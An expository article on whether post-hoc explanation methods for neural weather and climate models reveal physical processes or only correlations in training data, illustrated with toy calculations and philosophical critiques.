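# Do explanations of neural climate and weather models reveal physical processes or correlations in the training data?

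## Neural networks in climate science and the methods used to explain them

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Weather services and climate scientists use neural networks to forecast the weather, predict El Niño months ahead and replace parts of climate models. Physicists can read the equations of an ordinary weather model term by term but cannot read a network's tuned numbers this way, so researchers apply a second method to the trained network to find out which inputs a prediction depended on. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*. In climate science it is often a *heat map*, which scores each location in the input by its importance to the prediction.

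In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to predict whether the temperature near Seattle would be above or below normal three months later. Its only input was one month's sea-surface temperatures on a global grid of 4,050 boxes. On 168 months outside the training data, the network was right 62% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. It also gave a confidence for each prediction, and the most confident tenth were right 82% of the time, or roughly 14 months out of 17. Barnes and colleagues then averaged the heat maps of 63 confident, correct predictions. The tropical Pacific stood out in the region of El Niño, a warming that occurs every few years and shifts weather around the world.

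The map may show only that this network relies on the tropical Pacific. Even that could be false, since the method that drew the map might be wrong about the network. (An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what the network relies on, whether or not that makes physical sense.) The map doesn't establish the much stronger claim that the tropical Pacific affects the weather in Seattle. That claim is true, but meteorologists already knew of the link. They call a statistical link between the climates of distant regions a *teleconnection*. If temperatures in the tropical Pacific had merely risen and fallen in step with the real cause, training could have produced much the same network and map. The network would then have learned a *spurious correlation*, a link in the training data that does not reflect the cause-and-effect relation someone takes it for, and that can fail under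 new conditions. Barnes and colleagues write that their method "alone does not account for causation", and they leave the search for a mechanism to scientists who know the region.

In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) proposed that the interpretation of a network could be the scientific result, with the prediction only a means to it. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) more modestly offer "candidate hypotheses" about mechanisms. How much we can reasonably expect from explanations depends on what the networks do and what the explanation methods compute.

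### From equations to networks

The older kind of climate model is based on physics. According to the NOAA primer *Climate Models*, it divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of cells. In each cell, a computer solves equations for the movement of energy and matter, passes the results to neighbouring cells, and repeats the process for the next time step. Scientists set the *forcing*, meaning outside influences such as greenhouse gases and the strength of the sun. They test the model by starting it at a past date, often 1850, and comparing the results with what happened.

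The atmospheric cells are about 100 km across, according to LMD's *How does a climate model work?*, and a cloud is much smaller than that. Bracco, Brajart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*, give the general form of the difficulty. Let $x$ be the full state of the atmosphere, with $dx/dt = F(x)$, and let a bar denote averaging over a cell. Then

$$\frac{d\bar{x}}{dt} = F(\bar{x}) + \Pi, \qquad \Pi = \overline{F(x)} - F(\bar{x}).$$

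The extra term $\Pi$ appears because the average effect of a process differs from the effect of the average conditions. If half of a cell is damp enough for cloud and the other half is dry, the cell's average humidity may be too low for any cloud, in which case the coarse equations produce a clear sky. A *parameterization* is the component that estimates $\Pi$ from the cell averages. Traditional parameterizations combine theory with empirical fitting and are a large source of uncertainty in climate projections.

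Some experimental models use neural networks for this. In the "offline" approach, researchers run a computationally intensive fine-grained simulation, calculate $\Pi$ from it, train a network to predict $\Pi$ from the cell averages, and then put the network into the climate model. Bracco and colleagues report that such networks often perform well in isolation but badly once connected, because a small error in one step carries into the next. "Online" training avoids this mismatch by training the network while it runs inside the climate model, which takes much more computation. Google's NeuralGCM is trained this way, with a conventional solver computing the large-scale flow and a network computing the rest.

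AI weather models go further and replace the whole forecast model. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write the typical design as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the global atmosphere at time $t$ and $f_\theta$ is a network that predicts the change over one step, often six hours. The model then takes its own output as the next input, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) all belong to this family. None of them contains an equation for wind or heat.

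Neural weather models get some physics indirectly, through their training data. Nobody has measured the entire atmosphere every few hours for decades, so the networks learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) outlines a similar procedure that weather services use to start their daily forecasts, in which a short forecast supplies a first estimate of the atmosphere and an algorithm adjusts it towards the reports from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. Most AI weather models train on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. It stays close to the real atmosphere where observations are dense but relies more on ECMWF's model where they are sparse, so a network that reproduces ERA5 in those places has partly learned how that model behaves.

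Networks for seasonal prediction, which forecasts months ahead, are often small, like the one for Seattle, because data are limited. In *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature*, Provenzano, Gastineau and colleagues (2026) predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure that governs much of Europe's winter weather. Their network has 262,225 adjustable parameters and learns from 5,124 days of data. Because neighbouring days are so similar, they estimate that these amount to only 118 independent samples. With so many more parameters than independent samples, the network could easily fit coincidences.

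An *emulator* is a network trained to reproduce the behaviour of another model or of a physical system. AI weather models fit this definition, but the term more often refers to networks that simulate decades of climate. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight of these, all trained on ERA5 and driven by observed sea surface temperatures. The organisers left carbon dioxide out of the inputs to avoid a spurious correlation, because it rises so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when the big El Niños happened. This did not remove the problem altogether. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found that in most of the eight the stratosphere cools over the decades, as the real one has, although nothing in their inputs would cause it. One emulator reproduces a regular cycle in the stratospheric winds only in the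 years it was trained on.

Neural networks are also used to detect human influence on the climate. In earlier work that Barnes and colleagues cite, a network takes a single map of, for example, one year's temperatures and predicts the year. Natural variability gives little help with this, so the network has to find the regions where the response to greenhouse gases and other forcing stands out. The year is already known, so researchers are interested in the explanation of the prediction, a map of where human influence is easiest to see.

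By 2026 much of this is routine. ECMWF put AIFS into operation in 2025 (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). It released the second version in May 2026, alongside an upgrade of its physics-based system, which it still runs (ECMWF, 2026). The US weather agency NOAA launched its own global AI models in December 2025 (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). An experimental version of AIFS now forecasts six weeks ahead, and *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that it matches the skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

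Climate projection is less settled. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office, interviewed for Carbon Brief in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), points out that it concerns future climates outside the observational record. A spurious correlation can produce accurate weather forecasts for years but may not hold in a warmer climate, and there are no observations from that climate to reveal the failure in advance.

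### Sensitivity and attribution

The question of which inputs mattered for a forecast has at least two meanings. *Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Attribution* divides the forecast, or its difference from a reference forecast, into shares assigned to each input. Both can look the same when shown as a coloured map of the Pacific. Hui and colleagues treat them as separate strengths of an explanation and score explanations of El Niño forecasts on each.

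A toy forecast shows how far apart the two can be. Let $a$ be the warmth of the tropical Pacific and $b$ the position of the jet stream, both in made-up units in which zero is the average. Suppose that a trained network computes the temperature anomaly in some city as

$$f(a,b) = 3a + ab.$$

A warm Pacific warms the city, and the jet stream strengthens or weakens the effect. This month $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, so the forecast is $30 + 10 = 40$.

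The **gradient**, which the literature also calls saliency, is the sensitivity: the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of the output with respect to each input $x_i$. Here $\partial f/\partial a = 3 + b = 4$ and $\partial f/\partial b = a = 10$. A small nudge to the jet stream moves the forecast two and a half times as much as an equal nudge to the Pacific. (An AI weather model has millions of outputs, so the analyst must first choose a single number to differentiate, such as the average rainfall over one region.)

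**Input times gradient** multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The Pacific now scores $10 \times 4 = 40$ and the jet stream $1 \times 10 = 10$. The order has flipped, but neither method is wrong. The forecast is more *sensitive* to the jet stream, but the jet stream is close to normal this month and the Pacific is far from it. For a purely linear function, each product is exactly what that input contributes. For this function, the scores add up to 50, ten more than the forecast, because the term $ab$ is counted in full for both inputs.

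Provenzano and colleagues make their maps with a variant of this method, multiplying the absolute gradient by the absolute input. They call the results "sensitivity heatmaps", although multiplying by the input turns a sensitivity into an attribution. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the maps cannot show whether a warm patch of ocean raised or lowered the predicted index.

**Integrated gradients** repairs the sum. The analyst picks a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input against which to measure the attribution, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

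$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With the average state $(0,0)$ as the baseline, the derivative for $a$ rises from 3 to 4 along the line and averages 3.5, while the derivative for $b$ rises from 0 to 10 and averages 5. The scores are 35 and 5, which add up to 40. The method also helps where a network's response levels off. If the forecast stops rising once the Pacific is two degrees warmer than average, the gradient at three degrees is zero, even though the warmth produced the whole forecast. The average along the line is not zero, because it includes the gradients below two degrees.

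**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. SHAP, the usual implementation, treats the inputs as the players:

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and $f(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others take baseline values. The inputs are switched from baseline to actual one at a time, and each input's score is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order. Switching $a$ adds 30 if it goes first and 40 if it goes second, so $a$ scores 35. Switching the jet stream adds nothing if it goes first and 10 if it goes second, so it scores 5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for this simple function, but the two methods do not agree in general.

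An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the inputs, and the 4,050 grid boxes of the Seattle network have $2^{4050}$ subsets, so researchers approximate it in practice. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) discuss another, less obvious problem. Many of the mixtures of actual and baseline values are states that could not occur, such as a single box of El Niño water in an otherwise normal ocean. The training data contained nothing like them, so the network's output for them may mean very little.

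**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) is the method behind the Seattle maps. Toms and colleagues, who introduced it to the geosciences, describe the steps. Freeze the trained network, run one input through it, and take the value of the output of interest as the total "relevance". Then work backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, until all of it lies on the input map. In the basic rule the division follows the size of each contribution:

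$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = h_j w_{jk},$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer. Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 8 and −2. Its two feeders get 8 and −2. Under a popular alternative rule, which passes on only positive contributions, they get 6 and 0, and the evidence against the prediction vanishes from the map. So "LRP" names a family of methods, and a reader needs to know the rule. For the common type of network whose neurons set negative values to zero, Higgs and colleagues note that the basic rule comes out much like input times gradient.

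**Occlusion** replaces one input, or one patch of the map, with a neutral value, then reruns the network and records the change in its output. It needs no calculus. In the toy forecast, setting $a$ to zero removes all 40 units, and setting $b$ to zero removes 10. **Ablation** is the broader practice of removing an input or an internal component to see what changes. Removing an input without retraining tests whether this particular network uses it, while retraining after the removal tests whether a network can do without it. The answers will differ when two inputs carry nearly the same information. For example, a network may rely heavily on Pacific temperatures, yet recover all its skill from Pacific winds when retrained from scratch without the temperatures.

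Other methods analyze the network's internal computations. Some researchers examine a transformer's *attention weights*, which determine how much the network draws on one part of its data when updating another. Others use sparse autoencoders to split the network's internal activity into separate features.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients and SHAP require the analyst to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine the attributions. If we instead measure the toy forecast at $(10, 1)$ against $(10, 0)$, which has the same warm Pacific but an average jet stream, the reference forecast becomes 30. The Pacific does not differ from the baseline, so it scores 0, and the jet stream gets the full difference of 10 between the two forecasts.

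| Method | Pacific warmth $a$ | Jet stream $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 10 | (not a division) |
| Input times gradient | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, baseline (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Every row uses the same network and month. With the average state as the baseline, the scores explain why this month's forecast is warmer than a normal month's. With the warm-Pacific baseline, they explain why it is warmer than the forecast for an ordinary El Niño month, which a forecaster may well want to know.

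Input times gradient and the basic form of LRP also have a baseline, which their formulas fix at zero. Climate scientists usually feed their networks *anomalies*, or departures from the average, so zero means the average state of the ocean or atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues point out that this average state may never occur. With a baseline of zero, a region near its normal temperature also gets almost no score, however strongly the forecast would respond if that region warmed.

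### The adjoint

Meteorologists were computing sensitivities long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. Suppose a forecaster wants to know which features of today's atmosphere most affect the wind over Paris in two days' time. The brute-force way is to nudge one input of the weather model, rerun the forecast, and repeat for each of several million inputs. The *adjoint* of the model gives all the answers in one backward pass. If $J$ is the forecast quantity, here the wind over Paris, and the model takes $n$ steps from the initial state $x_0$ to the final state $x_n$, the chain rule of calculus gives

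$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = M_1^{\mathsf T} M_2^{\mathsf T} \cdots M_n^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n},$$

where the matrix $M_k$ holds the derivatives of everything that comes out of step $k$ with respect to everything that went in. The superscript $\mathsf T$ marks the transpose, which carries the sensitivity backwards through the step.

The left-hand side is a gradient, the same mathematical object as a network's saliency. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule in the same backward order as adjoint code, so obtaining a neural forecaster's gradients takes almost no extra work. Beucler and colleagues note that the adjoint code for a physics-based model takes a lot of work to write and maintain. In both cases the result holds only for small changes, and small changes soon grow large in a chaotic atmosphere.

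The adjoint describes how the equations of a physics-based model respond to small changes in their input, and the network's gradient describes how the fitted network responds. A scientist can compute both for the same storm and check the network's map against the adjoint's, instead of relying only on an expert's sense of what looks reasonable. The adjoint is an imperfect standard because it inherits the errors of its model. The comparison also works only for sensitivities, since meteorology has no equally well-established counterpart to attributions.

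## What an explanation must get right to describe a physical process

The Seattle heat map highlights the tropical Pacific, and it is natural to conclude that a warm tropical Pacific affects the weather in Seattle. Getting from the map to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful: the network really does rely on the tropical Pacific.
2. The network's dependence matches a dependence in its data, one that would still be there in a longer record of the same climate.
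3. That dependence is causal in the system that produced the data. If someone could warm the Pacific and change nothing else, the weather in Seattle would respond.
4. If that system is itself a climate model, it matches the Earth in this respect.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

An explanation map can be wrong even when the network has learned the correct physics. For example, if conditions in the Pacific were evidence against the network's prediction in a given month, the positive-only version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) omits the Pacific from the map, and a minor region appears to account for the whole prediction.

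The network can also learn the wrong strength for a real relationship. For example, Seattle might warm by half a degree for every degree of warming in the Pacific, but if the few El Niños in the training data coincided with very mild winters, the network might learn two degrees instead. A map faithful to the network would then show a Pacific influence four times too strong. Such errors are hard to rule out with small samples like the North Atlantic Oscillation network's.

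The third premise fails when the link is real but not causal. For example, a patch of the Indian Ocean might warm after every El Niño, and a network might rely on that patch to make predictions for Seattle. The link between the patch and Seattle would appear in a record of any length, but warming the patch alone would not affect Seattle.

The fourth premise matters because researchers often train seasonal networks on climate model output, since the observed record is short. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how the American climate model CESM2 warmed too much in response to carbon dioxide and turned out to have wrong particle concentrations in its cloud scheme. A network trained on that version of CESM2 could reproduce its clouds perfectly, and a faithful map would then describe a cause and effect that holds in CESM2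 but not on Earth.

People often call an explanation "misleading" without saying which premise has failed. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two of these cases. When inputs are correlated, an explanation method may incorrectly identify what the network uses. Or the network may rely on a proxy for the true driver, in which case even a perfectly accurate attribution map gives the driver a score near zero. Better explanation methods would help only with the first problem.

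### Three networks that fit the same data

A small example shows how little the training data may settle. Let rain equal $2M$, where $M$ is the moisture in the air, in made-up units. In the training data the temperature $T$ always equals $M$, as it roughly might over a warm ocean, where warmer air tends to be moister. Now consider the family of networks

$$f_w(M,T) = (2-w)\,M + w\,T.$$

When $T = M$, the output is $2M$ for any $w$, so every member of the family fits the training data perfectly. The table compares three of them, first on a training day with $M = T = 3$ and then on a day when $T$ has risen to 4 but $M$ is still 3. The true rainfall is 6 on both days.

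| Network | Forecast at $M=3$, $T=3$ | Share of the forecast due to $M$ / $T$ | Forecast at $M=3$, $T=4$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2M$ ($w=0$) | 6 | 100% / 0% | 6 | 0 |
| $M+T$ ($w=1$) | 6 | 50% / 50% | 7 | 1 |
| $2T$ ($w=2$) | 6 | 0% / 100% | 8 | 2 |

All three attributions are faithful. Because the networks are linear, input times gradient, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all produce these attributions when the baseline is zero. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that an attribution describes the physical process. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since another million days with $T = M$ still wouldn't determine $w$. Ablation with retraining doesn't help either, because a network retrained without one of $T$ and $M$ predicts perfectly from the other.

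The starting weights determine $w$. The usual training procedure corrects each weight in proportion to its input. Because the two inputs are identical, both weights get the same corrections and the difference between them never changes. If both weights start at 0, training ends at $M+T$. If they start at 1 and −1, it ends at $2M$, and if they start at −1 and 1, it ends at $2T$. Researchers normally draw the starting weights at random, so the amount of rain attributed to temperature in the explanation is also random.

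Real inputs are never perfectly correlated, so some networks fit real data better than others. But values in neighbouring ocean grid boxes are almost perfectly correlated, and in experiments with strongly correlated artificial inputs, Krell and colleagues found that attributions can vary dramatically between networks trained for the same task. Statisticians call a set of models that perform almost equally well but work differently a *Rashomon set*. An explanation may accurately describe how one of these models works without describing the physical process well.

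McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on scientific discovery with machine learning, generalises the point. A question about a mechanism is *identified* if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. "How much will it rain tomorrow?" has one answer as long as $T$ still equals $M$. "How much will it rain if the air warms and gains no moisture?" has a different answer for every $w$, and people ask this sort of question about a warmer climate. McCormick adds that many inputs make the problem worse, because real data cover only a thin slice of the possible input combinations, and models that agree within that slice can diverge sharply outside it.

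### Whether opacity is the obstacle

*Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart 2026), a survey for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, distinguishes AI as an object of knowledge from AI as a tool for gaining knowledge of other things. The first premise is about the network as an object of knowledge, and the last two are about the world it is supposed to help us understand. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn about the world from a network we don't understand well.

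Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. The model gives what philosophers call a *how-possibly* explanation, showing that mild preferences could produce segregated cities. Showing that they did so in any actual city required evidence about where people wanted to live, and researchers gathered some only years later. Knowing more about the model's code would not have helped. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain.

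Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and extensive medical knowledge already connects the look of a mole to cancer. Another predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its builders suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test was little help in predicting the disease. Its predictions seem to have reflected doctors' decisions as well as diseases. The last network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its builders took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Because the three networks are about equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they give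 us, Sullivan concludes that opacity isn't what limits understanding.

The Seattle map does well by this standard because meteorologists had evidence for the teleconnection before anyone trained the network. If the map had highlighted an unfamiliar patch of ocean, it would have offered a how-possibly explanation and a reason to look for evidence.

The third and fourth premises are good, but the argument depends on the first more than its conclusion suggests. Dermatologists know that a mole's appearance matters, but that does not tell them whether this network uses the mole or something else in the photograph. Sullivan answers that heat maps can reveal when a network relies on a proxy, as when a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but this works only if the heat maps are faithful. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*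 (2022), Sullivan argues that the stakes also matter, because values outside science help determine how serious a problem opacity is.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that "link uncertainty" misnames the problem. A network trained on observations already has an empirical link to its subject, which Schelling's board lacked, but nobody knows the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the network has found. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity accurately but don't include the mechanism that produces it. Jensen's term fits the rain example better. The network $2T$ has an excellent link to the rainfall data, but that link gives us no reason to think that temperature causes the rain.

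### Networks that represent no process

Suzanne Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, is harsher about neural parameterizations, arguing that they lack the testable physical assumption on which a traditional convection scheme rests. This *closure assumption* is a physical relationship between the conditions in a grid cell and the convection too small for the grid. One common assumption was that cumulus clouds form only where the air is unstable in a particular sense. A 1979 study of storms over the Atlantic found that convection was less active where instability was greater, which lowered confidence in models that used the assumption. Kawamleh argues that scientists could find this mistake by observing clouds, whereas with a neural parameterization they can only check how well its output fits. Even a good fit may mean little, because the network learns from a detailed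 simulation that other scientists have already tuned to match observations.

Kawamleh's main evidence is a network that Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine trained in 2018 on about a year of simulated convection. It reproduced the simulation's average climate and much of its variability, and it ran stably with the sea surface up to 3 °C warmer. At 4 °C warmer, the tropical rain belt became indistinct and unrealistic patterns appeared. Kawamleh lists three more studies in which networks failed to generalise, and infers that the 2018 network had learned no meaningful physical relation.

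That inference is too strong, because at 4 °C the inputs were outside the range of the training data, where nothing had constrained the network's output. Hooke's law also fails when a spring is stretched too far, but it is still a good physical relation for small stretches. The failure doesn't show what the network had learned within its training range. It does show that a network can fit today's climate well and still behave badly in a warmer one, which is enough to undermine the use of such a network for projections. Moreover, one of the three other studies concerned simple chaotic equations, not convection. The evidence is also old for a field in which two years ago "might as well be prehistory" (Gavin, 2026, *AI and climate modeling update*, RealClimate blog).

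Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining opaque models at all. She writes about decisions in courts and hospitals, but climate scientists often cite her argument. She argues that an explanation that matched the network everywhere would be the network itself, so anything simpler must misdescribe it somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin advises building a model that people can read from the outset.

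The objection works best against explanations that replace the network with a simpler imitation. A gradient, by contrast, is an exact fact about the network at one point, but it answers a narrow question, and people may take it for the answer to a wider one. A readable model may still misrepresent the world. The three rain networks are as readable as any model could be, and two of them misrepresent what causes rain. Rudin's proposal would mostly remove the first premise but leave the third unchanged.

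### Component-level understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues want AI researchers to learn from how climate modellers came to trust their own complicated models. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. *Instrumental* understanding is knowing how well a model performs. *Statistical* understanding is being able to make sense of its results through relationships between inputs and outputs. They think post-hoc explanations provide only this second kind. *Component-level* understanding is being able to identify a specific part of the model as the reason it fails or succeeds.

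The clearest machine learning example from O'Loughlin and colleagues is an AI weather model that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. It used Fourier transforms, which break a field into sine and cosine waves on a flat map whose opposite edges join up. A planet isn't shaped like that, and the mismatch caused problems at the poles. Bonev and colleagues replaced the Fourier transforms with spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on a sphere, and the model then ran stably for up to a year. O'Loughlin and colleagues doubt that a heat map would have helped much, because the fault was in the design and not in the choice of inputs.

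In another case, which bears more directly on physical processes, Beucler and others trained three networks to emulate convection. One had no physical constraints, one was penalized in training for violating conservation laws, and one had layers that enforced the laws exactly. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but both of the others were more accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. Its violations of the laws, measured in W² m⁻⁴, averaged about 458 in the original climate and about 300,000 in the warmer one, while those of the network with the laws built in stayed practically at zero. This result also counts against Kawamleh's pessimism, or at least refines it, because none of the three networks contained a representation of a cloud.

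The rain example suggests how a constraint can improve predictions without giving the network the right mechanism. Suppose the available water limits rain to $2M$, and the designers build that limit into a network that predicts $2T$. When $T$ is above $M$, the limit lowers the forecast to the correct value, $2M$. The limit has no effect when $T$ is below $M$, so the network predicts too little rain. The designers understand the limit they added, but the network still predicts rain from temperature.

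Component-level understanding is strongest for the parts that someone designed. For the parts that training produced, O'Loughlin and colleagues cite work on image generators by Bau and colleagues, who made particular objects, such as trees or doors, disappear from the pictures by switching off groups of units. Such experiments give good causal evidence about the network, but they don't show whether a dependence inside a weather network corresponds to one in the atmosphere.

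O'Loughlin and colleagues welcome, as a complement to their own approach, standard tests that researchers could use to score explanation methods and choose the best. But they consider such tests more of the same, because the tests apply input-output analysis to methods that are themselves input-output analyses. O'Loughlin restates the position in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (2026), where he argues that components are valuable because they let scientists answer questions such as whether an instability would persist if a particular module were different. He accepts that the answers will always be incomplete.

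In *Headlines and inside stories*, the Caltech climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) argues that how much explanation people need depends on how soon they can check the prediction. He accepts opaque weather models because forecasters can compare them with the weather every day. He also accepts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because laboratories can determine the structures independently. But cities build storm drains now for rainfall that may not test them for decades, so they have to trust climate projections before anyone can verify them. Schneider argues that this trust has to come from an "auditable causal chain" from the assumptions to the outcome, with links that scientists can test one at a time.

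On this view, an AI weather model could fail the third premise and still forecast well, though only in the present climate. Climate modellers disagree about where in a model the learned parts should go. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) contrasts Schneider's approach, which puts AI inside the equations of physics, with Christopher Bretherton's, which uses networks that learn how clouds behave from data.

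### How well physicists understand their own models

Both Schneider and O'Loughlin assume that scientists can understand a physics-based model part by part, and scientists have sometimes done so. In 1995, for example, Gleckler and colleagues examined a group of atmospheric models that implied ocean heat flowed northward in part of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed values and repeated the calculation. The heat then flowed towards the poles, as it should.

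Clouds also provide the best case of progress. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could not say whether changes in clouds would add to global warming or reduce it. In 2021 it stated with high confidence that they will add to warming. O'Loughlin and colleagues partly credit better schemes for turbulence in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where the relevant clouds form. Kawamleh emphasises fine-grained models that simulate those clouds directly. Either way, scientists improved a particular part of a model because they knew what it was supposed to represent.

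The fault in CESM2 did not show up in the standard simulations. Researchers noticed it when they simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable, although its predecessor had remained stable. Restoring the older scheme for cloud particles fixed the problem and led them to discover that the newer scheme produced the wrong concentrations. They understood the component only after it failed in an unusual test, and until then they had been using the model without knowing that anything was wrong.

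O'Loughlin and colleagues also acknowledge a limit in principle, which philosophers call *fuzzy modularity*. The parts of a climate model interact so strongly that the model's behaviour is not the sum of the behaviour of its parts. A modeller may know every equation and still be unable to say why the model does or does not produce the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large pulse of tropical rain that travels eastward over several weeks. Tuning makes explanation harder still, because modellers adjust uncertain parameters until the output resembles observations. An error in one part can then hide an error in another, so a model can match observations while misrepresenting the processes behind them.

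Adding physical detail has not reliably improved climate models. According to Balaji (2026), in *The calibration deficit*, the latest models are better than the previous generation at reproducing aspects of the present climate but generally worse at reproducing the historical record of global warming. Balaji hypothesizes that methods for setting the parameters have not kept pace with the models. He proposes using AI to set the parameters while leaving projections to models that represent physical processes.

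Physicists can therefore trace many particular faults to parts of their models, often in retrospect, but they do not understand whole models this way. A cloud scheme still has a stated purpose, unlike a group of units in a trained network, so observations of clouds can show that the scheme works badly. Researchers must work out what the group of units does before they can test it in the same way, and working that out is itself a matter of explanation.

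### Checking, suggesting and establishing

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept nearly all of this criticism, because most of them do not claim that a heat map proves a mechanism. Higgs (2026), writing on a data assimilation blog, presents explanation tools as a new class of diagnostics, some similar to those scientists routinely apply to physical models. Krell and colleagues list three uses: judging whether a model performs well for the right reasons, guiding repairs when it doesn't, and suggesting hypotheses about the world.

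*Checking* a model requires a faithful explanation and some prior knowledge, but the network doesn't have to be right about anything. A physicist who sees the attribution 0/100 for the network $2T$ knows that rain needs moisture and can reject the network before the climate changes. Explanations have exposed non-causal correlations in neural convection schemes this way. An absurd map from a faithful method is strong evidence against a network, but a sensible map is only weak evidence for it, since the network may use the right region in the wrong way. Checking works best where scientists already know roughly what the answer should be.

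An explanation needs to get even less right to *suggest* a hypothesis. A scientist may get a hypothesis from anywhere, even a wrong map, provided that someone tests it. Krell and colleagues cite work by Rugenstein and others, who trained networks to relate the pattern of surface temperatures to the radiation at the top of the atmosphere. The explanations revealed geographical dependencies that disagree with the equations usually used for this relationship, which gives physicists something definite to investigate. The fair test of explanations in this role is how often their hypotheses hold up when tested, compared with those from a simpler method such as an ordinary correlation map. If the explanations change whenever someone retrains the network, investigators will waste a lot of time.

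Establishing a mechanism requires all four premises, and the evidence for the last two has to come from outside the explanation. McCormick recommends that anyone who claims a mechanism do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that single it out, test it against its rivals with an intervention or data from a different environment, or report the rival mechanisms that remain. For the rain networks, a single day on which temperature and moisture diverge would be enough for such a test.

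Such evidence can take a long time to find. McCormick's example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells and stagnant water predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up cities often improved people's health, so acting on the theory seemed to confirm it. Germ theory became compelling only once researchers had evidence that separated the effects of foul surroundings from the effects of exposure to particular microbes.

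## Tests of explanation methods on artificial data and against one another

On real climate data, nobody knows how much each patch of ocean contributed to a forecast, so a heat map that looks reasonable may still misrepresent how the network made the forecast. To test explanation methods, researchers need a problem whose answer they know in advance, and the simplest option is to create an artificial one.

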